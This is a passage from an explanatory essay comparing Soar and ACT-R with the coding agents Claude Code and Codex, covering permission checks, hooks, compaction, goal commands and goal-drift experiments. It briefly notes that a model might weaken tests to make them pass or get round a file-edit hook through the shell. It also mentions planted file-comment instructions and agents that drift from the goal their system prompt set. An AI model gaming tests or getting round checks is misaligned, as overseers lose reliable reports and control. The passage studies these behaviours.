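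Chunking reduces this work when a similar situation returns, but it also gives Soar more rules to match, which can slow down every later decision, even when the new rules don't help. Much of the slowdown comes from partial matches. If a rule begins by looking for any block on the table, Soar may have to consider dozens of blocks before finding that none of them meets the other conditions. Chunking is designed to order the conditions so that there are as few of these matches as possible.

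Laird, citing Assanie's results, reports that the analysis needed for chunking adds very little time and that the gains are much greater than the overhead, but he gives no figures. The fall from 1,263 rules to 8 suggests that matching should also take less computation, but a general rule can match in more ways than a specific one, so the number of rules is not a reliable measure of speed.

### Goals that never fade

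Soar's stack of states has the same perfect memory that Altmann and Trafton criticised in ACT-R's goal stack. If a robot spends five minutes searching for an object in a substate, the "fetch" operator will still be selected in the state above. The operator does not lose activation, and the robot does not need a cue to remember it.

This objection matters mainly for models of people. Soar's stack is also less rigid than ACT-R's was, because a change at any level can end all the goals below it. But the agent then loses those goals completely, whereas the people Hodgetts and Jones interrupted seemed to keep at least part of their plan. A Soar agent that loses a substate has to plan again from the beginning, unless it had stored its progress elsewhere or learned rules from that substate.

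A more human pattern of forgetting would therefore have to come from the memories outside the substates. Wray and Laird suggest that a theory of memory, such as Altmann and Gray's, could govern how long the agent keeps information in the top state. Goals in long-term memory raise the opposite concern, since the agent may fail to retrieve them. Soar's *Publications* includes a 2013 paper by Li and Laird on this problem, *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*.

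## A coding agent in which the model picks each action

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model picks each action and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. The software normally receives one proposal at a time. ACT-R compares the utilities of all matching rules, and Soar weighs preferences for and against each operator. Claude Code has no separate step for comparing possible actions, so any comparison takes place inside the model.

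### Repairing a failing test

Suppose a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example that Anthropic uses to explain the loop. Before the first call to the model, the scaffold assembles the input. It includes Anthropic's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, any earlier conversation and the request itself. It also includes CLAUDE.md, a file in which programmers record a project's conventions. The repair then takes four passes through the loop:

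1. The model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The scaffold runs it and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of auth.test.ts, the file of tests. The scaffold adds both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of `npm test`. All three tests pass.
4. The model reports that it has fixed the bug and requests no tool, so the scaffold ends the run.

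In the third pass, the model requested the test run before it could see whether the edit had worked. The scaffold can run several read-only tools at once, but tools that make changes run one at a time, so the tests ran on the edited file.

Control of the run is divided between the model, the scaffold and the user:

| Decision | What normally makes it |
|---|---|
| Which tool to use, and with what inputs | The model |
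| Whether a request may run | Rules and settings, then the user or a second model |
| Whether requests run together or in turn | The scaffold |
| When to replace old context with a summary | The scaffold, as the context window fills up |
| Whether the work is finished | The model |
| When to give up on unfinished work | The model, the user, or a limit set in advance |

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows what a tool request looks like in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold describes a tool called "shell" and lists its inputs: a command and, optionally, a folder and a time limit. To read a file called README.md, the model outputs the tool's name, the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. The request also has an identifying code, which the scaffold repeats on the result so that the model can tell which request it answers.

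The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole record each time. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each pass adds 2,000. Four calls then contain 52,000 tokens in total. OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation for the unchanged part, leaving 16,000 tokens to process from scratch, but only if each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

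Codex therefore avoids editing its record. If the user changes the permissions partway through, Codex leaves the original message in place and adds a new one at the end. The context then contains both, and the model has to follow the later one. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly adds a note when a file the model has read changes on disk. Soar removes a proposal or simple inference as soon as the facts behind it change, but in these coding agents a conclusion that relied on the old file stays in the context, and the model has to work out that it no longer holds.

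### What the scaffold checks before a tool runs

Before running a tool, Claude Code puts the request through a series of checks, in an order that Anthropic publishes:

1. **Hooks.** These are scripts or other checks that users attach to fixed points in the loop. They can deny the request or pass it on.
2. **Deny rules.** If one matches, Claude Code blocks the request.
3. **Ask rules.** If one matches, the request goes straight to step 6.
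4. **Permission mode.** This general setting can approve whole classes of action. "Accept edits", for example, approves changes to files in the project folder.
5. **Allow rules.** If one matches, Claude Code approves the request.
6. **Approval.** Claude Code asks the user, or calls a function that a developer has written to make the decision.

Suppose the programmer has written no rules or hooks and is using Manual mode. The first `npm test` reaches step 6, where the programmer can approve it once, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about commands that begin this way. If the programmer chooses the last option, Claude Code saves an allow rule, and the second `npm test` passes at step 5. Claude Code can read the two files without approval, but it needs approval to make the edit.

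Interactive terminal sessions now usually start in auto mode instead of manual mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Code still determines when to consult this model and what happens after its decision.

The order of the rules matters more than how specific they are. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule covers all commands that begin with `aws`, which control Amazon's cloud services. The rule blocks `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command. In Soar, the more specific preference sometimes wins, as when a direct comparison between two operators overrides a "best" preference.

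A deny rule is closer to Soar's "prohibit" preference, which no other preference can override. But when Soar prohibits one operator, it can still choose among the others. Claude Code has only the model's one request, so it returns a refusal in place of the tool's result and calls the model again. The model then usually tries something else or reports that it cannot continue.

A programmer can also keep the model from making some requests by denying an entire tool, which removes the tool's description from the context. A narrower rule leaves the description in place and blocks only matching requests. Rules for commands match the text of the command, not its effects. For restrictions that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network connections that commands can reach.

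Hooks are the part of Claude Code that most resembles a production system. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that each hook has a triggering event, an optional filter and an action. The event might be the start of a session, a tool request or the end of the model's response. All matching hooks run in parallel, and for a tool request Claude Code applies their most restrictive answer. If one hook logs every command and another denies commands that delete whole folders, the first logs a request to delete a folder and the second blocks it. A hook that returns no answer does not approve the request, which must still pass the remaining checks.

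During the repair, the model might weaken the tests to make them pass. A programmer could add a hook that denies any request to edit auth.test.ts, but the model could still change the file through a shell command unless other restrictions prevented it. The programmer could instead write "do not edit the tests" in CLAUDE.md, which would affect what the model is likely to request but not what Claude Code allows.

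### What ends a run

By default, a run ends when the model produces output without a tool request. The scaffold does not check whether the tests pass. They did in the example, but the run would have ended the same way if the model had reported success after the second pass. Bolin points out that the final message can also be a question to the user, which ends the run with the work unfinished.

Users can limit the number of passes. With a limit of two, the run would stop before the edit. With a limit of three, the model would fix the file and the tests would pass, but the run would end with an error because no pass was left for the final report. Whether the loop ends normally or with an error is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the repair worked.

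Users can also limit spending. The scaffold can count the cost of a response only after receiving it, so a run can exceed the limit by the cost of one response, or by more if other agents are working for the main one. If the user sets neither limit, the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic warns that this can take a long time for an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

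### One proposal without rivals

In the third pass, the model could have changed auth.ts in several ways or requested another file. The scaffold received one edit, with no alternatives or scores. Claude models can generate reasoning before a request, and users can adjust how much, so the model's reasoning may have covered other edits first. However, the scaffold does not require this reasoning to compare options, and it acts only on the request.

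The scaffold therefore cannot distinguish an edit that was an obvious choice from one that barely beat another. When Soar's preferences do not separate two operators, Soar detects the tie and deliberates. A language model with no good reason to prefer one edit may still request one, and the format of the request does not mark it as a guess.

Some other agents do compare proposals. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe a planner by Webb and colleagues that divides the work among six modules, each a language model with its own role. One module proposes actions, another predicts their results and a third evaluates them. The planner also searches possible sequences of actions, and it performs well on the Tower of Hanoi. They also describe a system that plays a guessing game called Wavelength. A model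 generates several possible clues, and separate calls estimate how well each would convey the intended meaning.

A simpler method, self-consistency, generates several answers to the same question and chooses the most common one. But Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, warn that when a model evaluates its own output, the evaluation may be as unreliable as the output. Comparing actions also takes more computation. An agent that used one call to list three actions and a separate call to rate each one would need four calls per step instead of one.

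When repairing a test, it often makes sense to try one edit and run the test. The result is better evidence than a model's prediction of it, and a bad edit is easy to undo because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. Trying an action first makes less sense when Claude Code cannot reverse it, as with a change to a remote database. The permission checks can block a bad proposal of this kind but cannot find a better one.

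### Which instruction takes priority

The model also has to choose between conflicting instructions. In Codex, each item in the initial input has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's servers supply the system message, and "assistant" refers to the model's own earlier messages. Codex uses a developer message to describe which folders the agent may write to and when it has to ask for permission.

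If a user's request contradicts the developer message, the model should follow the developer message. Training makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranking instruction, but no part of the scaffold compares the two and removes the lower-ranking one. This priority is weaker than a "prohibit" preference in Soar, since the model can still follow the other instruction. Bolin describes what should happen in a conflict but gives no figures for how often OpenAI's models keep to the order of priority.

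The order also leaves some conflicts unresolved. Codex gives the user role both to a project's standing instructions and to the programmer's latest request, so they have the same rank. They conflict if, for example, the standing instructions forbid changes to auth.ts without a review and the programmer asks for an immediate fix. Codex generally puts more specific instructions later, but Bolin does not say that the later instruction takes priority.

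Text that arrives through a tool poses another difficulty. In Bolin's example, the contents of a file return to the model as a tool result with no role. If a comment in auth.test.ts contains an instruction to delete another file, the four roles alone do not determine how much weight the model should give it.

The scaffold can enforce important limits itself instead of relying on the model's judgement. Codex describes its sandbox to the model in a developer message and also applies the sandbox to shell commands, so the restriction holds for those commands even if the model ignores the message. Nothing enforces an instruction about coding style in this way unless a programmer writes a test or hook for it.

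### ReAct and the analogy with production rules

The loop in these agents follows ReAct, a pattern that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers had already found that language models generally do better when a prompt asks them to write out their reasoning. ReAct extended this to agents by having the model write a "thought" about the problem, act, and then read the result. Wray and colleagues report that ReAct significantly improved responses in several domains but at least doubled the number of calls. Later researchers have questioned how much of the improvement came from dividing up the problem and how much from the examples in the prompt.

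In 2023, Sumers, Yao and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework for describing language-model agents in terms borrowed from cognitive architectures. Liu and colleagues credit it with organising a wide range of work by the kinds of memory and action that agents use, but note that it leaves open how to build them. CoALA also compares a language model to a probabilistic production system. A production rule for text might replace a string with a longer one, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a string. Each continuation can therefore be seen as a rule's action, and its probability as the chance that the rule fires.

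The analogy works well for the basic cycle. In both kinds of system, the current contents of memory determine what can happen next, and the result changes that memory for the following step. The method of choosing is also similar, because a language model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula that ACT-R uses for utilities and Soar uses for Boltzmann selection.

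A language model chooses tokens, while ACT-R chooses whole rules. If a tool request is 20 tokens long and each token has a 98% chance of being chosen given the tokens before it, the chance of that exact request is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The remaining 33% may include other ways of writing the same command. So the model has no single number for "run the tests" that corresponds to a rule's utility in ACT-R.

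Rewards change the utilities of ACT-R's rules, but a language model's weights normally stay the same during a run, so a command that fails in one pass has no lower utility in the next. The model may still avoid the command because the error message is in its context, but if the message is removed, the model loses that information unless the scaffold has saved it elsewhere.

The biggest difference is that a programmer can see exactly when a production rule will match, and can add a condition if it fires at the wrong time. A language model has no separate rule for rerunning tests after an edit, and any part of the context may affect whether it does so. Adding "always rerun the tests" to CLAUDE.md makes this more likely, but it does not create a rule whose conditions the scaffold checks. The analogy therefore describes the form of the model's output better than it explains how the model chooses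 actions, because the model lacks the inspectable conditions and separate utilities that make ACT-R's choices predictable.

### Plans, goals and commitment

Wray and colleagues compare ReAct with older agents and find that it lacks an explicit commitment step. Many of those older agents generate candidate goals or actions, commit to one, and later reconsider whether to keep it. Soar does this when it proposes, selects and retracts operators. So do belief-desire-intention architectures, in which a desire becomes an intention once the agent commits to it. After reconsidering, the agent can keep its choice, drop it, or return it to the list of candidates.

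ReAct has steps for observing, reasoning and acting, but none for committing to one of several possibilities. In the repair, the model might write that the bug is probably in the code that checks passwords. That sentence stays in the context and may influence the next edit, but the scaffold does not record it as the chosen explanation or test whether the model should abandon it. Wray and colleagues ask whether adding a commitment step would improve ReAct's reasoning, but they leave the answer to experiment and do not show that lacking the step makes agents worse.

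To-do lists look like a partial answer. Codex has a tool that lets the model write and update a plan. Claude Code has similar tools, which mark each task as pending, in progress or completed. However, Anthropic now provides the Claude Code tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones can keep track of several steps without a written list. This suggests that the list was mainly a memory aid. It was never a full commitment, since the model wrote the entries and could change them at any time. But without the list, users have less evidence of what the model is trying to do.

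Claude Code's plan mode comes closer. The model explores the project and proposes a plan before editing any source code, and the programmer can approve the plan. Approval is an explicit commitment, though the programmer makes it rather than the model. It also takes Claude Code out of plan mode, which changes what the agent can do. After that, none of the standard permission checks compares an edit with the plan. If the model departs from the approved plan, the plan helps only if the model or the programmer notices.

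Goal commands add a persistent test for completion. Codex gained one in April 2026, as Willison (2026) reports in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. The user states a goal, and Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison found that the command works mainly by adding prompts at the end of a turn. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the first instruction and the standard for completion. The user can pause, edit or clear the goal.

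In Claude Code's version, a second model judges whether the work is finished. For the repair, the programmer might set the goal "`npm test` exits without errors, and auth.test.ts is unchanged". According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores this goal and sends it, along with the conversation, to a small, fast model whenever the main model stops. If this second model returns "not yet met", the main model continues, with the second model's reason as guidance. If it returns "met" or "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal.

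This commits the agent to an outcome, because the main model can no longer end the work just by reporting success. But the second model cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only from the conversation. If the main model has not run the tests, there are no results to check, and the second model may have to rely on the main model's claim that the work is done. A programmer who wants firmer evidence can attach a hook that runs the tests whenever the main model stops, so that code decides whether they pass.

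The goal commands only partly provide the reconsideration that Wray and colleagues describe, which would check whether a goal is still desirable as well as achievable. Suppose the main model finds a note that another team will delete auth.ts tomorrow. The repair is still possible and unfinished, so Claude Code's three verdicts give the second model no natural way to indicate that the repair is no longer worthwhile. The main model can mention the note, but the user may have to clear the goal.

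A goal command also doesn't specify a method. The main model can try a new explanation of the bug on every pass while the stored goal stays the same. This flexibility is useful when the first explanation is wrong, but the scaffold has no test for whether the model is changing course too readily or too late. Anthropic and OpenAI's descriptions of these commands also don't include a comparison of the same agent with and without a stored goal, which is the kind of experiment needed to answer Wray and colleagues' question.

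## Long-running agents that must keep a goal

A task that lasts for hours can produce more text than a language model's context window can hold, so the scaffold has to shorten or remove some of it. The agent's goal is part of that text and can be lost unless the scaffold keeps a separate copy. An agent can also stop following a goal that is still in its context, and most of the experiments concern this second problem.

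### What happens to an instruction

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to replace the login system of a large app without logging out existing users. The request enters the context as a message, and every later tool result adds more text. After a few hours, the request may be twenty tokens among several hundred thousand.

When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code compacts the conversation, replacing it with a summary. From then on, the agent depends on the wording of the request in the summary. If the summary mentions the new login system but leaves out the existing users, the agent loses half of its goal.

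Other instructions depend on how they entered the context, as Anthropic explains:

| Instruction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It stays unchanged. |
| Main CLAUDE.md file | Claude Code reads it again from disk. |
| CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder | It is absent until the agent next uses a file in that subfolder. |
| Request in the conversation | It survives as far as the summary covers it. |
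| Hook | It still runs, because it is code and not text in the context. |

Subfolder instructions return much as a goal does in Altmann and Trafton's model, with the file as the cue. This works well if the agent is about to edit the file. But the agent could plan a change to the payments code without opening anything in the payments folder, and so without seeing the rules for that code.

Claude Code also restores some of the agent's recent work. According to Anthropic, it re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only the file's location.

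A gentler method, clearing, removes only the results of old tool calls. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) illustrates both methods with an agent that reviews eight documents on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By default, compaction in Anthropic's API starts at 150,000 tokens, so four documents trigger it. Clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and replaces all but the three most recent tool results with short placeholders. The context still shows that the model read a document, and the model can request it again. Compaction can save more space because it shortens the whole conversation, including the user's messages, but its summary has no placeholders for what it omits.

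### Notes for the next session

An agent that continues its work in a new session starts with an empty conversation, so it needs notes from earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder in which Claude can create, read, edit and delete files. When a developer provides this tool, Anthropic adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to record progress, with a warning that the model's context window "might be reset at any moment".

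For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the agent use its first session to write a progress log and a checklist of features before starting the work. In each later session, the agent reads both files, works on one feature, and then updates the log. It should mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, because a false entry such as "login finished" could mislead it in every later session.

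Anthropic described a scaffold of this kind in November 2025. According to AI Engineer (2026), an initializer agent turned a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each with a flag showing whether it had passed its tests. The agent also set up a progress file, a startup script and a Git repository, which records every version of the code.

Anthropic later explained why its engineers had preferred a fresh start to compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost coherence as its context filled up. It also tended to finish early when it seemed to be approaching the context limit, which the engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction did not prevent this, so they had the scaffold clear the context and start a new agent with a handoff file. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and with that model they returned to one continuous session with automatic compaction.

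The newer scaffold also specified the goal in more detail. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Before each stage, a coding agent and a testing agent agreed on a "contract" that defined when the stage would count as finished. The contract for one stage, a level editor for video games, had 27 criteria.

Anthropic compared this scaffold with a single agent, giving both the same one-sentence request for a program to make video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the game in it did not respond to the controls. The game in the scaffold's program worked, though the scaffold's run cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison used only one request, and one engineer judged the results. The scaffold also added both testing and written goals, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

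With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers removed the stages and their contracts but kept the planner and the tester. This version built a music program in about four hours for $124, and the coding agent worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The tester still found that users could not move clips along the timeline, even though the specification required it. The written specification did not ensure that the agent finished everything in it, but it gave the tester something to check the work against.

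### Drifting from a goal that is still in the context

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal that stays in their context. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt set a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal, profit, but contained no direct instruction to change its goal.

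They measured drift by comparing the share of available money the agent put into suitable stocks with the share in a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. The maximum score was 1.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply gave them the goal of maximising profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most. Telling them to treat profit as their only goal and ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

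Clear instructions helped less when the agents had to switch goals. In another test, the system prompt set the goal of reducing emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero for its purchases in all 240 runs, including some in which it had pursued profit for 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. But in the hardest conditions, it did not always sell enough of the stocks it had bought earlier. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

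Arike and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the context's length from that of its contents. They replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. With one exception, drift was much lower than before, so distance from the system prompt cannot explain most of it. In a second variation, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

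The second result is weaker evidence because an agent that copies nonsense fails to use its tools at all, which counts as drift even though the agent is not pursuing the wrong goal. Most correlations between this test and the original were also not statistically significant.

Still, if copying causes this kind of drift, it would resemble Norman and Shallice's capture errors more than forgetting in ACT-R. The goal has not decayed, since its text is still there, but the agent would be following a well-established sequence of actions instead. These agents seemed to form such a habit within a single run, whereas a person takes years.

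### How newer models do

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from a weaker model. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal. They then gave its transcript to another model, which continued for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally increased the drift. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

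In the most difficult version, GPT-4o mini had followed a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then continued for ten more. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the other models recognised the new goal and spent new money accordingly but kept the old stocks, somewhat like Norman and Shallice's card-sorting patients. These models would pass a test that only required them to state their goal.

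Some of this apparent drift may have come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini did much better when the system prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The setting also mattered. When the agents had to order patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift, and only Qwen3 still drifted notably after taking over under pressure.

These results suggest an advantage of fresh starts that Anthropic's engineers do not mention. A new agent that receives only the specification and a progress file does not have hundreds of examples of its predecessor's mistakes in its context. But if the predecessor has drifted, its notes may describe the wrong goal. None of these experiments tested handoffs by notes.

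*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies a more realistic case, in which agents build software while obeying a constraint in their system prompt. It identifies three likely causes of drift: a clash between the constraint and the model's own values, pressure to break the constraint, and accumulated context. If values are a cause, how well an agent keeps one goal is a poor guide to how well it will keep another.

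GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025, and their successors may better resist inherited drift. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggests that newer models stay on task for longer, but it does not include a test in which they take over from an agent that has already drifted.

Longer contexts can cause trouble even without a competing goal. Models reportedly recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect known as context rot. In Menon and colleagues' trading tests, most models also drifted more after 32 quarters than after 16, though the longer runs also contained more examples to copy.

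Benchmarks of long tasks do not separate these causes either. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites TRIP-Bench, on which agents completed at most half of the easy tasks and under 10% of those in the hard subsets. Runs could involve 150 tool calls and 200,000 tokens, but agents might fail the hard tasks at any length. Upreti and colleagues propose varying the distance between a fact and its use, and extending sessions past the context window, while keeping the rest of the task fixed, but they have not yet run these tests.

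### Choosing what to retrieve

An agent with a large store of notes has to find the right one. An influential early solution came from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a village in which a language model controlled each inhabitant. As Wray and colleagues explain, it retrieved memories by their recency, importance and relevance. The agent rated importance itself, and relevance depended on how similar a memory's meaning was to the present situation. The system scaled the three scores to between 0 and 1 and added them up:

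*score* = *recency* + *importance* + *relevance*

Suppose a villager decided three days ago to warn a neighbour about a leaking roof, and now meets the neighbour. The intention might score 0.5 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, for a total of 2.2. A remark about the weather made a minute ago might score 1, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 1.4, so the intention ranks higher.

In ACT-R, spreading activation corresponds to relevance and base-level activation to recency, but importance has no direct counterpart. If the villager thought of the roof only once, three days ago, the intention's base-level activation would be −½ ln(259,200), or −6.2. A cue that adds 2 would still leave it far below a retrieval threshold of −1. To remember, the villager would have to think of the roof again in the meantime.

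Base-level activation also counts every use of a memory. If the villager had thought of the roof 100 times at about that moment instead of once, the memory's activation would be higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. The recency score in Generative Agents depends only on when the agent last retrieved the memory, so the other 99 uses would make no difference.

When no memory is suitable, ACT-R reports a failure, but Generative Agents still retrieves something, because a ranking always has a top item. Wray and colleagues point out that its agents also cannot choose to search for a particular memory, because retrieval is automatic. By contrast, Claude can open any file in its memory tool's folder, but apart from the check at the start, it retrieves nothing unless it chooses to look.

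In all of these systems, a person wrote the rule for storing or ranking memories. Memory-R1, from 2025, instead trains a model to manage its own store. As a conversation proceeds, the model can add, update or delete a memory, or do nothing. Another model then answers questions using the store, and the first model receives a reward when the answers are correct.

If a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout, an untrained model may treat the second statement as a correction and delete Buddy from its memory. A model trained with Memory-R1 updates the memory to include both dogs. Memory-R1 needed only 152 question-answer pairs for training, and it outperformed earlier memory systems at answering questions about long conversations.

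In ACT-R, experience changes a memory's activation but not the formula that calculates it, whereas this kind of training changes the policy. AgeMem is also trained this way. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) puts AgeMem in its highest category, for mechanisms in which experience changes how the agent makes later control decisions.

However, answering questions correctly is only indirect evidence that an agent will keep its goals. A question about the dogs cues the agent's memory of them. An agent that has promised to protect existing users has to remember that promise while editing the login code, when nobody is asking about it.

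### Is the context window a working memory?

The context window fits the definition of working memory, because it holds the information that can directly affect the next step. But it loses information in a different way from the working memories of ACT-R and Soar:

| | ACT-R's buffers | Soar's working memory | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One chunk per buffer | No fixed limit | A fixed number of tokens, up to 1 million in many current Claude models |
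| Usual cause of loss | A rule replaces or clears the chunk. | A rule deletes the item, or the facts or state that supported it disappear. | The scaffold summarises or clears text to make room. |
| Gradual loss | Only after the chunk moves to declarative memory | Not normally | Removal is sudden, but recall of the remaining text worsens as the window fills. |
| Sign that something is missing | A failed retrieval | Sometimes an impasse | A placeholder or file reference, if the scaffold leaves one |

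Why an agent loses information matters most when that information is a goal. An ACT-R agent can protect an intention by rehearsing it, but in a context window, loss depends mainly on how much text has accumulated. One long test log can trigger a compaction whose summary omits a condition the agent was relying on a minute earlier. Repeating the condition may make the summary more likely to include it, but does not guarantee this.

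The loss also becomes abrupt at compaction. Before that, context rot makes a long window somewhat like ACT-R's declarative memory, since the text is still there but the model may fail to use it. Compaction then removes the original wording completely. A good cue can retrieve a weak chunk in ACT-R, but it cannot retrieve the removed wording unless the scaffold has stored a copy.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes choosing what to keep in the context window as risky, because it is hard to know which tokens the agent will need later. The service it presents therefore records every event in a log outside the window. The service can return to any part of this log, for example to re-read what led up to a particular action.

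An agent still needs a reason to check the log, and a summary that has dropped the condition about existing users may give no hint that the condition ever existed. The agent therefore can't reliably notice that it has forgotten to do something. An ACT-R agent can't either, because ACT-R reports a failed retrieval only if a rule has requested one, so an agent that never tries to recall an intention gets no warning.

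### When a written goal is a commitment

A progress file makes a goal easy to keep, but a commitment also needs reconsideration, which means checking whether to keep or drop the goal. Wray and colleagues propose that the agent do this periodically. They add that chat models tend to resist major changes of direction, so a model may need help abandoning a goal as well as keeping one.

Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments supports this. After 15 quarters, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. No message announced the change, so it was easier to miss than a change in most real projects. But a model that keeps pursuing the old goal in this way is not showing commitment in Wray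 and colleagues' sense, because it has not reconsidered the goal.

Claude Code's goal command supplies an explicit test, which a second model applies. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code also restores an unfinished goal when the user resumes a session. It drops the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as running out of credit, but keeps it through temporary failures such as an overloaded server.

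Users can write their own conditions for dropping a goal. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". A programmer who knew that another team might delete auth.ts could add "or stop if auth.ts is due for deletion", which would let the second model end a repair that was no longer worthwhile. In a similar example for Codex in OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, the agent improves a set of prompts until they reach a target score, but stops if further changes would need guidance on policy. These clauses work like the Soar rule that drops the goal of fetching a parcel once somebody else has fetched it, but they cover only the reasons for stopping that the user has foreseen.

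A stored goal also has to reach the model. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes how Codex keeps one goal for each thread of work in a database, with a status such as active, paused or complete. Compacting the conversation doesn't change this record. But *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a fault in which compaction partway through a turn could stop Codex from prompting the model to continue with the goal. The goal then stayed in the database but had no effect on the agent, much like a goal in Soar's episodic memory that the agent has not retrieved. Vaughan's workaround was to split the task into smaller goals.

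All of these tests check the goal, not the method of reaching it. Anthropic's engineers added a test of the method to a scaffold for designing websites. After a separate agent graded each version, the design agent had to decide whether to refine its approach or try a completely different one if the scores were not improving. In one run, it spent nine rounds on a conventional page for an art museum, then replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Later versions were generally better, but an engineer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one.

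## What language-model agents do when they are stuck

A language-model agent can be stuck without any part of the system detecting it. Soar reaches an impasse whenever it cannot select or apply an operator, but a language model can nearly always produce another step, whether or not the step is justified. Developers have therefore added recovery methods, ranging from trying again to repairing part of a structured plan. Most of these methods start only when a tool, a test or another program reports a failure.

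### Failures with and without a signal

If the agent repairing auth.ts runs `npm test` and the command times out, the scaffold returns an error that the model can respond to. A failed test also clearly shows that something is wrong, although it may not show why.

Repetition is harder to detect. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) describes long runs in which an agent returns to an old line of inquiry, asks the same question again or suggests the same fix twice. Each request may look reasonable by itself, so a scaffold that checks requests one at a time can miss the repetition.

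A confident mistake may give no sign that anything is wrong. If the model edits the wrong function and a weak test still passes, the run ends with a report of success. Soar has the same weakness, because an impasse arises only when knowledge is missing or contradictory.

A scaffold can make some silent failures visible by requiring the agent to state its hypotheses and predictions in advance. Under the scheme in *Making Software Meaningful*, the agent must form a hypothesis that supports a code change before committing the change. A further rule can require a planned experiment, whose result is then compared with the hypothesis's prediction. An agent that predicted three passing tests and got two would have a recorded mismatch to explain. But a wrong hypothesis can still lead to a correct prediction, especially if the tests are weak.

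### Trying again and writing down what went wrong

The simplest response to an error is to repeat the request. This works well when failures are random. If a web service fails on 20% of calls and each failure is independent, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.8%. But if the request contains a misspelt file name, all three attempts will fail.

Reflexion, a method from 2023, gives the agent a reason to do something different. After an attempt, a language model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent stores it for the next attempt. For example, the model might write that the agent searched the kitchen twice and should start with the bedroom. Wray and colleagues report that such reflections help on later attempts at the same task but little or not at all on other tasks.

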